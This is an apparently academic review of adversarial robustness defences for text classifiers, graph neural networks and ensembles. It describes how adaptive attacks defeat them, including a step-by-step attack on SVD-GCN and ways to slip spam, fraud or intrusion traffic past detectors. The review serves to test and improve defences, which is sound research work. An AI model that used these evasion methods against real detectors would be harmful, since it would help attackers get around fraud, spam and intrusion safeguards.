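Dang and Ma (2025) claim that their defence achieves high robustness with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Their paper, *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. The defence learns where the whole-text embeddings of ordinary texts usually lie, a region Dang and Ma call the manifold. If a new text's embedding looks too unlikely, the defence moves it to the nearest point in that region before the classifier labels it.

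The table shows BERT's accuracy without and with the defence.

| Texts | Unaltered | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7% → 92.7% | 6.1% → 52.6% | 3.8% → 40.1% |
| News topics | 94.7% → 95.1% | 14.7% → 53.8% | 4.1% → 45.3% |
| Yelp | 95.2% → 95.3% | 5.2% → 54.0% | 5.4% → 48.5% |

Keeping ordinary accuracy is less unusual than the title suggests. A2T and Ivgi and Berant's training also kept it, and *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen Minh and Luu, 2022) had already reported the same result for a similar defence.

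Dang and Ma mention the danger of gradient masking and adaptive attacks, but they report results only for TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, standard attacks that are not designed to get past the purifier. An adaptive attacker would look for replacements that change the predicted label while keeping the embedding likely enough that the purifier leaves it unchanged. Attacks of this kind helped Carlini and Wagner defeat all ten image detectors they tested in 2017. Dang and Ma's evidence that adversarial texts lie outside the normal region comes from TextFooler examples, which were not designed to stay inside it.

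The ranking of defences is uncertain even under the standard attacks. Dang and Ma report that BERT with FreeLB had 29.4% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler, but Wang and Lin report 8.6% for the same combination. The two papers report almost identical figures for undefended BERT, so the FreeLB settings probably explain much of the gap. The gap is about 21 points, more than three times the purifier's lead over the next-best defence in the same test.

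## Do defences make graph classifiers robust?

Attacks on graphs tend to leave traces. For example, most of Metattack's changes added edges between nodes of different classes. Few graph defences train on attacks, and most instead try to remove the attacker's edges or limit their influence. Their developers usually tested them with static attacks, in which Nettack or Metattack targeted an undefended network. The defences did much worse when researchers attacked them directly.

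### Filtering edges

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, noticed that attacks mostly link nodes with different features. Their defence, Jaccard-GCN, measures what two linked nodes u and v have in common:

J(u, v) = (features that both nodes have) / (features that at least one of them has)

If one abstract contains 20 words from the vocabulary, another contains 15, and they share five, J is 5/30, or about 0.17. The defence deletes every edge whose J is at or below a threshold and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

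In one example, Nettack attacked a paper in Cora-ML that had three edges. It deleted an edge to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target. A filter that removes edges between dissimilar papers catches both added edges even at a very low threshold, but it can't restore the deleted one. An attacker who knows about the filter can also add edges to papers on another topic that share a few words with the target.

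GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the network, using the network's current representations of two linked nodes before each layer. It drops the edge if their cosine similarity is below 0.1 and otherwise gives more weight to edges between more similar nodes. In *GNNGuard*, Zhang and Zitnik (2020) tested the defence against influencer attacks, which change the target's neighbours rather than the target. In one of their tests on Cora, the attack cut accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%, and GNNGuard raised it to 66.5%.

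### Simplifying or relearning the graph

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes an adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The strongest patterns describe broad structure, such as large groups of papers that cite each other. In the 2020 conference paper *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues found that Nettack mainly changed the weak patterns. Their defence, SVD-GCN, keeps only the strongest patterns, for example the top 50, and gives the simplified graph to a GCN.

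They supported this with a short calculation. Changing n edges at a single node creates a pattern of strength √n. Nettack is usually allowed to change two more edges than the target node has, so an attack on a node with seven edges has a strength of √9 = 3. If the defence keeps only patterns stronger than 3, it should discard most of the attack. On Citeseer, the defence cut Nettack's success rate from 98% to 36%.

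Entezari and colleagues also designed LowBlow, an attack on the strong patterns. It worked, but it visibly changed how many nodes had one edge, two edges and so on. When they adjusted the attack to preserve these numbers, it changed weak patterns instead. They concluded that an attack on the strong patterns would be noticeable.

ProGNN, from *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), learns a cleaner graph during training. It starts with a copy S of the adjacency matrix and alternates between training the GNN on S and changing S to lower this sum:

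training loss + distance between S and the original graph + penalties for many patterns, many edges and edges between dissimilar nodes

The entries of S can take any value from 0 to 1, so ProGNN can weaken a suspicious edge without deleting it.

### Random copies and robust averages

GRAND, from *Graph Random Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (2020), uses data augmentation. Each training step works as follows:

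1. Make a few copies of the graph's features. In each copy, erase all the features of randomly chosen nodes, for example half of them.
2. Average every node's features with those of nodes up to a fixed number of steps away.
3. Classify the averaged features with a network that doesn't use the edges again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce both its errors and the disagreement between copies.

A node's neighbours are missing from many of the copies, so the network learns not to rely on any one of them.

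Soft-Median, from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), changes how a node combines its neighbours' information. Suppose a fraudulent account and its three neighbours each score +1, and the fraudster adds one neighbour that scores −5. The average falls to (4 − 5)/5 = −0.2, and the account passes as legitimate. The median is still +1, and stays there until the fraudster adds a fourth such neighbour.

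An exact median is awkward to train with, so Soft-Median takes an average that gives less weight to neighbours farther from the median. A neighbour at distance c from the median has a weight proportional to e^(−c/T). With T = 1, the added neighbour has a weight of e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, and the average is 0.996.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences into categories and attacked seven, usually the most cited in each category. They chose the seven before running any experiments and reported the results for all of them. The seven were the six defences above and RGCN, which represents each node by a range of values and gives less weight to uncertain nodes.

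The researchers used two small citation graphs, Cora-ML with 2,485 nodes and Citeseer with 2,110, and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. The attacker knew everything about the model and could change edges but not features. The tests covered evasion and poisoning attacks on either single nodes or the whole test set. The researchers also tuned most defences, and the undefended GCN, to make them more robust without losing ordinary accuracy.

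Each defence needed its own changes to the attack:

| Defence | How the researchers adapted the attack |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Considered only edges that the filter keeps |
| SVD-GCN | Favoured edges that survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | Attacked several copies trained from different random starting points |
| GRAND | Used the same random erasures at every step, and started from changes that had worked on ProGNN |
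| GNNGuard | Let gradients pass through the similarity cut-off |
| Soft-Median | Computed distances from the median for all nodes, so that missing edges also had a gradient |
| RGCN | Needed little change beyond preventing numerical errors |

One poisoning attack combines Metattack's gradients, computed through the training process, with PGD's fractional edges. Unlike Metattack, which commits to one edge at a time, it can undo earlier choices.

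Mujkanovic and colleagues compared results across budgets by plotting accuracy against the number of changed edges and measuring the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, because below that level a defender would do better to use that network instead.

The area used to measure robustness was on average 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under attacks made for an undefended GCN. When the adaptive attacks targeted the whole test set, almost half of the defences were less robust than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equally robust.

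GRAND and Soft-Median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than originally reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but was less convincing on Cora-ML. Models with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to be more robust, so these experiments don't show the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that is common for images.

The comparison with the GCN may even overstate the defences' relative robustness. All the figures are upper bounds on robustness, and better attacks are more likely to lower the defences' figures than the GCN's. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, but the attacks used against most of the defences were among the first designed for them.

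No single attack would have exposed all of these weaknesses. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median, while the best attacks on SVD-GCN added edges between well-connected nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but warned that SVD-GCN would have partly passed without the graphs made specifically to attack it.

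Most of the defences were too slow for larger graphs. The researchers ran one experiment on arXiv, a citation graph with about 169,000 nodes, using a version of Jaccard-GCN for numerical features. This defence gave some protection against a static attack but did slightly worse than the undefended GCN against an adaptive one. They ran the experiment only once, so the small difference may be due to chance.

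### Breaking SVD-GCN

Ordinary attacks fail against SVD-GCN for two reasons. Nettack uses up its perturbation budget on edges that the defence's low-rank approximation removes, and the gradient through the SVD is too unstable to be much help in finding better ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about three days to get a first working attack on SVD-GCN, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

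They estimated in advance how much of each new edge would survive. If v₁ to v_r are the r patterns that the defence keeps, node j gets the score

p_j = v₁(j)² + v₂(j)² + … + v_r(j)²

where v₁(j) is node j's entry in the first pattern. An edge between nodes i and j gets the weight w_ij = (p_i + p_j)/2. The attack then has four steps:

1. Simplify the original graph once, and keep the result fixed.
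2. Approximate the simplified version of any altered graph by adding the attacker's changes to this result, each multiplied by its weight.
3. Use the gradient of this approximation to choose which edges to change.
4. Test the altered graph on the real defence, with the SVD restored.

Suppose two central papers each have 100 neighbours with no other links, and the defence keeps the four strongest patterns. Each central paper scores 1 and each neighbour scores 0.01, so an edge between the central papers has a weight of 1 and an edge between two neighbours has a weight of 0.01. If the unweighted gradient is 0.5 for the edge between central papers and 2 for the edge between neighbours, the weighted values are 0.5 and 0.02. The attack therefore adds the edge between the central papers, whereas an unweighted attack would choose the edge between neighbours.

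On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. LowBlow, an earlier attack, did less damage even though it filled the adjacency matrix with fractions, which a real attacker can't do.

Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that a defender who has never seen the original graph has nothing to compare the altered one with. This counts against a reply Entezari and colleagues might make, that the new attack is noticeable. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that effective attacks on an undefended GCN can change the strong patterns, so removing the weak ones may not stop even an attacker who doesn't know about SVD-GCN.

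### Passing the test by memory

The study of seven defences left out adversarial training, partly because attacking it during training would have taken too much computation. The researchers also thought that the gains reported for adversarial training came from other techniques. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that this was largely true, and that the standard test was flawed.

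Adversarial training works the same way on graphs as on images, except that the attacker changes a graph. In all eight earlier papers that Gosch and colleagues list, the training graph already contained the test nodes and their edges, and only the nodes' labels were hidden. The attacker altered this graph after training.

A model can pass such a test by storing the original graph G and using it in place of whatever graph it receives:

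f_memory(G′) = f(G) for every altered graph G′

This model has the same accuracy as f on the original graph and keeps it under attack. For example, a fraud detector could store Monday's payment network and repeat Monday's answers on Tuesday. It would ignore any edges a fraudster added overnight, but it would also ignore every honest new payment and have no answer for new accounts. The test doesn't reveal this because only the attacker changes the graph.

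No earlier paper had built a model that did this openly, but a technique called self-training had a similar effect. The developer trains a network on the labelled nodes, uses it to guess the labels of all the other nodes, and trains a second network on the known and guessed labels together. The guesses cover the test nodes, so the second network learns labels for them that were predicted from the unaltered graph.

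In 2019, Xu, Chen and colleagues combined self-training with adversarial training. Gosch and colleagues later separated the two on Cora and found that self-training accounted for most of the gain, and that adversarial training alone sometimes made the network less robust. They then used both techniques to train a more flexible network, letting the training attack change as many edges as the graph contained. The network's accuracy stayed almost constant under very strong attacks because it had memorised the label that went with each node's features.

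### What remained after the correction

Gosch and colleagues then removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them back only for evaluation. They attacked each trained network directly, so the attacks were adaptive.

They also changed the network. A GCN combines neighbours by a fixed rule, whereas GPRGNN learns how much to rely on nodes at each distance:

output = γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H

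H holds numbers computed from each node's own features, Â is the adjacency matrix scaled as in a GCN, and training sets the weights γ₀ to γ₁₀. If attacks make direct neighbours unreliable, training can shift weight to the node itself or to more distant nodes.

The table shows accuracy before and after an attack that could change 25% of the edges around the test nodes, with changes at any one node limited to half its original number of edges.

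| Graph | GCN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0% → 45.3% | 74.2% → 50.8% | 73.7% → 70.1% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% → 48.5% | 83.5% → 57.0% | 83.3% → 74.4% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% → 52.8% | 78.8% → 54.0% | 80.5% → 74.7% |
| WikiCS | 74.6% → 35.4% | 72.8% → 49.7% | 73.3% → 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% → 15.8% | 40.0% → 28.4% | 37.8% → 33.8% |

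Adversarial training helped a lot even when the network could not have memorised the answers, and it reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly on most graphs. The network's design also mattered. On Citeseer, a GCN with the same training reached 56.2% accuracy under attack, while Soft-Median reached 61.5% without adversarial training.

Limiting how many edges an attacker can change at each node affects what the network learns. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, so an attacker with only an overall limit can replace all the neighbours of many nodes, which may change their true labels. On a small example graph, GPRGNN trained against such an attacker learned to ignore the edges almost completely. When the attacker was limited at each node, GPRGNN became robust but still used the edges.

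The new method also works on larger graphs. On the arXiv graph, each pass of adversarial training took about ten seconds and used less than 20 gigabytes of memory, while the 2019 method would have needed several terabytes. After this training, the attacker needed about twice as many edge changes to push accuracy below that of a network that ignores edges.

The table may still overstate the protection, because the same attack method produced the training and test examples. When Gosch and colleagues removed the test attack's per-node limit, the Citeseer network's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 60.9%, still far above the GCN's 38.0%. All these results are for evasion attacks that change edges. In a poisoning attack, the defender has only the altered graph to train on, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that adversarial training might then reinforce the attacker's changes.

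### Re-tests and new defences in 2026

GNNGuard performed best on three citation graphs in the large re-test by Ngo and colleagues. When Nettack could change one edge on Cora, it fooled GNNGuard on 6.8% of the target nodes, compared with 29.6% for the undefended GCN. GRAND ranked second among the defences.

The attacks were different, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the 2023 study. Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly against the defended networks and found that this made little difference, but they deliberately left out attacks designed around each defence's mechanism.

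The more sophisticated attacks seem to have been poorly suited to the defences, probably because they were optimised for a different network. A simple baseline attack chooses edges from the nodes' features and numbers of links, without using gradients or a copy of the model. On the citation graphs, it ranked last of seven attacks against undefended networks, but it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended ones.

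The re-test also shows that a perfect robustness score can be meaningless. GNNGuard deleted every edge in Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. Edge attacks could then no longer change its predictions, because it had stopped using the graph.

RUNG, which limits the influence of neighbours that differ greatly from the rest, was the best defence on Chameleon and Squirrel. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), which introduced RUNG, argues that earlier robust averages fail under large attack budgets because each outlier still biases the result a little. It reports that RUNG beat the other defences under adaptive attacks, mainly on graphs where linked nodes tend to share a class. Ngo and colleagues tested defences on graphs no larger than Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes. On the arXiv graph, they could complete tests only for two undefended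 networks.

New defences are still often tested with standard attacks. *GJDNet* (2026) reports high accuracy under Nettack and under Min-Max, the version of graph PGD that retrains the network during the attack. On Pubmed, however, an older defence did better once the attacker changed at least 10% of the edges. These results don't show how well GJDNet would withstand an attack aimed at its method of separating useful from harmful information. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, still lists ProGNN and GNNGuard as representative defences. It also asks whether real attackers can rewrite edges as freely as attackers can in most tests.

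*GPromptShield* (2026) explains that defences based on a single property fail because the attacker can add the same property as a constraint on the attack. It favours training a detector on many adversarial edges so that the detector learns what makes them unusual. But in 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated image detectors trained in much the same way, so this idea also needs to be tested against an attack designed to evade the detector.

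*RGDM* (2026) did test an attacker who knows the defence. RGDM uses a diffusion model to generate extra edges, then trains another defence, SG-GSR, on the enlarged graph. In one adaptive test, Metattack changed 25% of the edges after RGDM had generated the new ones, and SG-GSR still performed better with RGDM than without it. An attacker who controls only the original graph would need a different method, such as changing it so that the diffusion model generates harmful edges.

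Adversarial training has also spread to attacks on features. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the worst change to a simplified GCN that leaves out σ, as Nettack's substitute does:

change to node i = constant × √(dᵢ + 1) × w

Here dᵢ is the node's number of edges, and w is the combination of features to which the network's weights respond most strongly. Nodes with more edges therefore receive larger changes, and all nodes change in the same direction. Developers can compute these changes directly instead of running many PGD steps during training. On Cora and Citeseer, training on them recovered a substantial part of the accuracy lost to the same attack. A test with a different attack would be stronger evidence of robustness.

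The largest improvement comes from a network intrusion detector. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) simulated infected computers that hide by opening harmless connections to random targets. For a botnet called Menti, adversarial training raised the average detection rate from 2.7% to 92.6%. Training on examples with a few added connections also protected against attacks that added many more. However, an attacker who knew the retrained detector could choose the connections that mislead it most, rather than random ones.

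## Do ensembles make classifiers robust?

No defence described so far stops every attack, so developers often combine several and hope that each will catch what the others miss. An ensemble turns the outputs of several models or defences into one decision. Ensembles often improve accuracy on ordinary inputs because different models make different mistakes. They stop an attacker only if the models still make different mistakes on inputs the attacker has chosen.

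### Three filters and one spammer

Suppose three spam filters each miss 10% of spam and block 1% of legitimate mail, and their errors are independent. A spam message then gets past all three with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The table shows how the ensemble's error rates depend on the rule for combining the filters.

| Rule | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 10% | 1% |
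| Block if any of the three flags the message | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Block if at least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |

If the filters never blocked the same legitimate message, the 2.97% would rise to 3%. An operator who can tolerate only 1% would have to raise the filters' thresholds and miss more spam.

The three filters no longer fail independently when a spammer targets all of them. Suppose an advertisement scores +3 with each of three linear filters, and some harmless words have a weight of −0.8 in all of them. Adding four of these words gets the message past all three filters, the same number needed to get past one. If each harmless word affected only one filter, the spammer would need four for each, or twelve in total, but the attack would still succeed.

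Attackers can treat several neural networks as one in the same way. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes an attack that follows the gradient of a weighted average of the networks' scores. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* adds that attacking several models at once is an effective way to make examples that transfer to other models.

### Combining weak defences

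*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences with attacks designed for each one. The developers of two of them had chosen the parts to cover each other's weaknesses.

Feature squeezing simplifies an image by rounding its colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and by smoothing it, which removes large changes to a few. The detector classifies the original, rounded and smoothed versions, and flags the image if the resulting probabilities differ too much. In its developers' tests, it correctly told ordinary from adversarial images 99.74% of the time, but the attacks were not designed to evade the defence.

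He et al. looked for images that get the same wrong label in their original, smoothed and rounded versions. They followed the gradients for the first two and used the rounded version, which has no useful gradient, only to check the results. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. The table shows the average Euclidean length of the changes.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
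| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector that uses both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, evading the combined defence took a change 23% larger than evading colour rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, it took a smaller change than evading rounding alone. This is odd, because an image that evades the combined defence will almost always evade rounding too. The attack on rounding alone probably missed the smallest changes that would have worked, so its result overstates the strength of that defence.

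The second combination, for MNIST, has one network that recognises all ten digits and 20 specialists that recognise only some of them. For each digit, one specialist covers the digits that attacks most often confuse it with, and another covers the rest. If the networks disagree too much, the system rejects the image. He and colleagues attacked it by minimising the summed losses of all the networks that could give a chosen wrong label. The attack made these networks agree on the wrong label for every image, with an average change of 2.50, 81% more than for a single network. That comparison probably overstates the ensemble's robustness, because the attack on the ensemble had to produce a randomly chosen label, while the attack on the single network seems to have needed only some wrong label. For labels that the original digit is often confused with, the average change was 1.86.

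The third combination joined three CIFAR-10 detectors designed separately by different teams, and flagged an image if any of them did. He and colleagues attacked it using the merged network from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attacks, with the highest of the three detectors' scores as D(x). The average change to an image rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18, which people still couldn't see. According to He and colleagues, this is only slightly more than the change needed to evade the strongest detector alone.

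They also measured how strongly the detectors' failures depended on each other by attacking one detector at a time and testing the resulting images on the other two.

| Images made to evade | Also evade the separate network | Also evade the inner-layer detector | Also evade the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Detector that reads inner layers | 51% | – | 92% |
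| Detector that measures how typical the last layer's output is | 21% | 18% | – |

At most 49% of the images made to evade only the inner-layer detector failed against a second detector, and at most 8% failed against the third, so at least 43% must have evaded all three.

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argued in *ATHENA* for using many more weak defences. They trained up to 72 classifiers for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, each on images altered in one way, such as by rotating, shifting or denoising them. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, error rates usually fell as the ensemble grew. But the test with a fully informed attacker used only FGSM. A stronger test would use PGD and average the gradient over all the classifiers.

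### Training networks to fail differently

If shared weaknesses are the problem, developers can train the networks to have different ones. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, re-tested four methods that do this:

- ADP pushes the networks to give different scores to the wrong classes.
- GAL pushes their gradients to point in different directions.
- TRS does the same as GAL and also makes each network's loss smoother.
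- DVERGE trains each network on adversarial examples made for another.

These methods can make an ensemble look robust by making the networks' gradients cancel out. If brightening a pixel raises one network's loss by 1 and lowers another's by 1, the average gradient for that pixel is zero, so an attack that follows the average does not change the pixel.

An attacker can fool an ensemble without fooling every network in it. Suppose an ensemble averages the outputs of three networks, which give a malicious file probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 of being malicious. Two of the three are right, but the average is 0.40, so the file passes. MORA, an attack by Yu and colleagues, weights each network based on how much fooling it further would change the ensemble's output. It often succeeded while most of the networks were still right.

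The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of ensembles that average the probabilities from eight networks. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.01, about a third of the usual limit.

| Training | Unaltered | Developers' or reproduced test | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.5% | 20.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL | 92.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| TRS | 73.0% | 23.6% | 16.5% | 15.6% |
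| DVERGE | 91.7% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.6% |

With three networks instead of eight, accuracy under MORA was 25.3% for DVERGE, 7.6% for TRS and below 1% for the other two. Even DVERGE failed against larger changes. *DVERGE* (2020) reports that the accuracy of its eight networks fell from 56.5% with a budget of 0.01 to 10.7% with 0.03. The paper also found a sign of gradient masking in ADP, whose eight networks, at a budget of 0.02, had 4.9% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 0.4% under transferred examples.

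Diversity training works better against adversarial examples made on other models, the threat it was designed for. In *TRS* (2021), the TRS ensemble was the most robust of those compared when the attacker made examples on a separate set of three networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows the same pattern within ensembles. Networks trained with ADP, DVERGE or TRS often resisted examples made for other networks in their ensemble, but none resisted examples made for itself.

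Another way to create diversity is to train the networks on different tasks. In an ensemble with error-correcting output codes, each network predicts whether the input belongs to a particular group of classes. The system then picks the class whose expected outputs best match the networks' predictions, so a few wrong predictions may not change the result. Yu and colleagues say that an earlier version of this idea was not robust. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) redesigned it and found it more robust than ordinary ensembles under adaptive attacks. Adding adversarial training improved it further.

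### Voting and random choice

How an ensemble combines its members can also hide weaknesses from an attack. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) points out that a majority vote has no gradient. Attackers can get around this by summing the networks' scores or, as Yu and colleagues did, by replacing each vote with a smooth approximation.

Majority voting was usually the least robust way to combine the networks' outputs under the MORA attack, even though the attacker has to fool at least half of the networks. An ensemble of eight DVERGE networks had 46.1% accuracy with voting, 55.6% with averaged probabilities and 60.5% with averaged scores. A vote ignores confidence, so a network that is only just wrong counts as much as one that is clearly right.

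Some ensembles instead pick one network at random for each input. The attacker can't know which network will be used, but an example that fools all of them works every time. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) showed that a standard test can give very misleading results for such a system. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of an adversarially trained classifier and trained the cleaner briefly, which masked the gradient. They then built an ensemble that picks at random among three of these combined models.

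| CIFAR-10 classifier | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice among three | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The gradient-free Square Attack revealed much of the gradient masking in the single model but failed against the ensemble, probably because the ensemble's scores kept changing from one query to the next. The cleaner hardly changes an image, so Boytsov and colleagues left it out when they made adversarial examples for their adaptive attack on the classifiers. With only 500 test images, the difference between 15.2% and 18.2% may be due to chance, so random choice added little or no robustness.

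Boytsov and colleagues also tested choosing among three networks at random, without the cleaner. When the networks had the same design and ordinary training, even plain PGD cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 2%, because it found changes that fooled all three. With three different designs, all adversarially trained, plain PGD left accuracy at 64% to 67%. AutoAttack, which averaged its gradients over the random choices, cut accuracy to between 29% and 47%, depending on the training budget. These accuracies were slightly below the individual networks' average under PGD.

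### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed an ensemble inside a single network, which they called "ensemble everything everywhere". It seemed to reach high robustness without adversarial training. The defence has three parts:

1. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds random noise to each.
2. It attaches a small classifier to many of the network's layers, so that each layer gives its own scores.
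3. It combines the scores with a rule called CrossMax. The rule rescales the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then takes the third-highest score for each class. One or two extreme layers therefore can't decide the answer.

Besides its results under AutoAttack, the defence showed another sign of robustness. When its developers altered a blank image to raise the score for "cat", cat-like features appeared. This often happens with adversarially trained networks, while ordinary ones usually produce what looks like noise.

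Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the noise and CrossMax were masking the gradient. To check the original test, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

In their own attack, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples, then tested the examples on the full defence. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack, with changes to each pixel kept within the usual limit of 8/255.

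| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also replacing CrossMax during the search | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also tuning the steps and the loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 images per dataset, but the drops from 62% to 11% and from 48% to 14% are far too large to be due to chance.

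The first version of the paper reported accuracy near zero because of a bug in its attack. Fort (2025) found the error and described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The largest pixel change was about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. Fort says it could in principle reach 160/255, 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as ten times too large. They corrected the attack and now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

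Fort replied that the defence still has some robustness. In a preliminary test with correctly limited changes, a stronger, 54-layer version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is still less than half of the 48% measured with AutoAttack. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, the audience mostly agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. They saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of classes, so this doesn't show how common such cases are.

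### Borrowing examples from other models

Ensemble adversarial training, proposed by Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2017, uses the ensemble only during training. They trained and froze several networks, attacked them, usually in a single step, and trained a new classifier on the resulting adversarial examples. These examples don't depend on the new classifier, so it can't learn to classify them correctly just by masking its own gradient, as can happen in training with FGSM. For the same reason, the examples don't adapt to its weaknesses as it changes, which makes the method closer to data augmentation than to standard adversarial training.

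Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues say in *Strength in Numbers* (2018) that the resulting classifiers were strongly robust to black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues later acknowledged that more elaborate black-box attacks transferred much better and reduced their models' accuracy.

### Separating the ensemble from the training

Many robust ensembles also use adversarial training, so their results don't show which of the two makes them robust. Grefenstette and colleagues separated the two effects on CIFAR-10, using 500-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 per pixel.

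| Classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 4% |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 44% |
| One larger network, adversarial training | 47% |
| Two networks, each adversarially trained alone | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

Adversarial training accounted for 40 points of accuracy on attacked pictures. Averaging two separately trained networks added three points, no more than using a single network with about as many parameters as the pair. Training the two together, with every attack aimed at their average, added another five. Joint training also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87%, compared with 84% for the single adversarially trained network.

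In a shorter test, the ensemble of two ordinary networks had 38% accuracy after 20 steps of a similar attack. That result alone would have made it seem nearly as good as adversarial training, but the longer test showed that it had almost no robustness.

An ensemble of four networks trained together had 49.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, while the same networks attacked one at a time had between 23.7% and 43.9%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each network may be most confident on the images where it is robust, and so count for more in the average on those images. The study came before AutoAttack and MORA, so the gain may shrink under these newer attacks.

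Adding networks to an ensemble doesn't always make it more robust, even with adversarial training. When Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles with a perturbation budget of 0.03, accuracy was 42.7% with three networks, 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 83.8% to 86.7%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have chosen the least robust ensemble.

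Combining predictions can make a strong attack more effective. The majority vote of three independent voters is right 64.8% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) found a similar effect in a network that adds random noise to its own layers. Combining 50 noisy runs raised accuracy by about eight points under weak attacks but lowered it under strong ones, when most of the runs were wrong.

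### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble for text

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) combined averaging with adversarial training for text in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. During training, the method replaces each word's embedding with a random mixture of the embeddings of the word, its synonyms and their synonyms. If "good" is at (0, 0) and "decent" is at (3, 0), a mixture of 80% "good" and 20% "decent" is at (0.6, 0). The method also uses gradients to search for the mixtures that raise the loss most, and trains the classifier on those.

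To classify a new text, the method makes 16 random versions of it in the same way, using only direct synonyms, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. This resembles randomised smoothing, which can also prove robustness, but Zhou and colleagues offer no proof.

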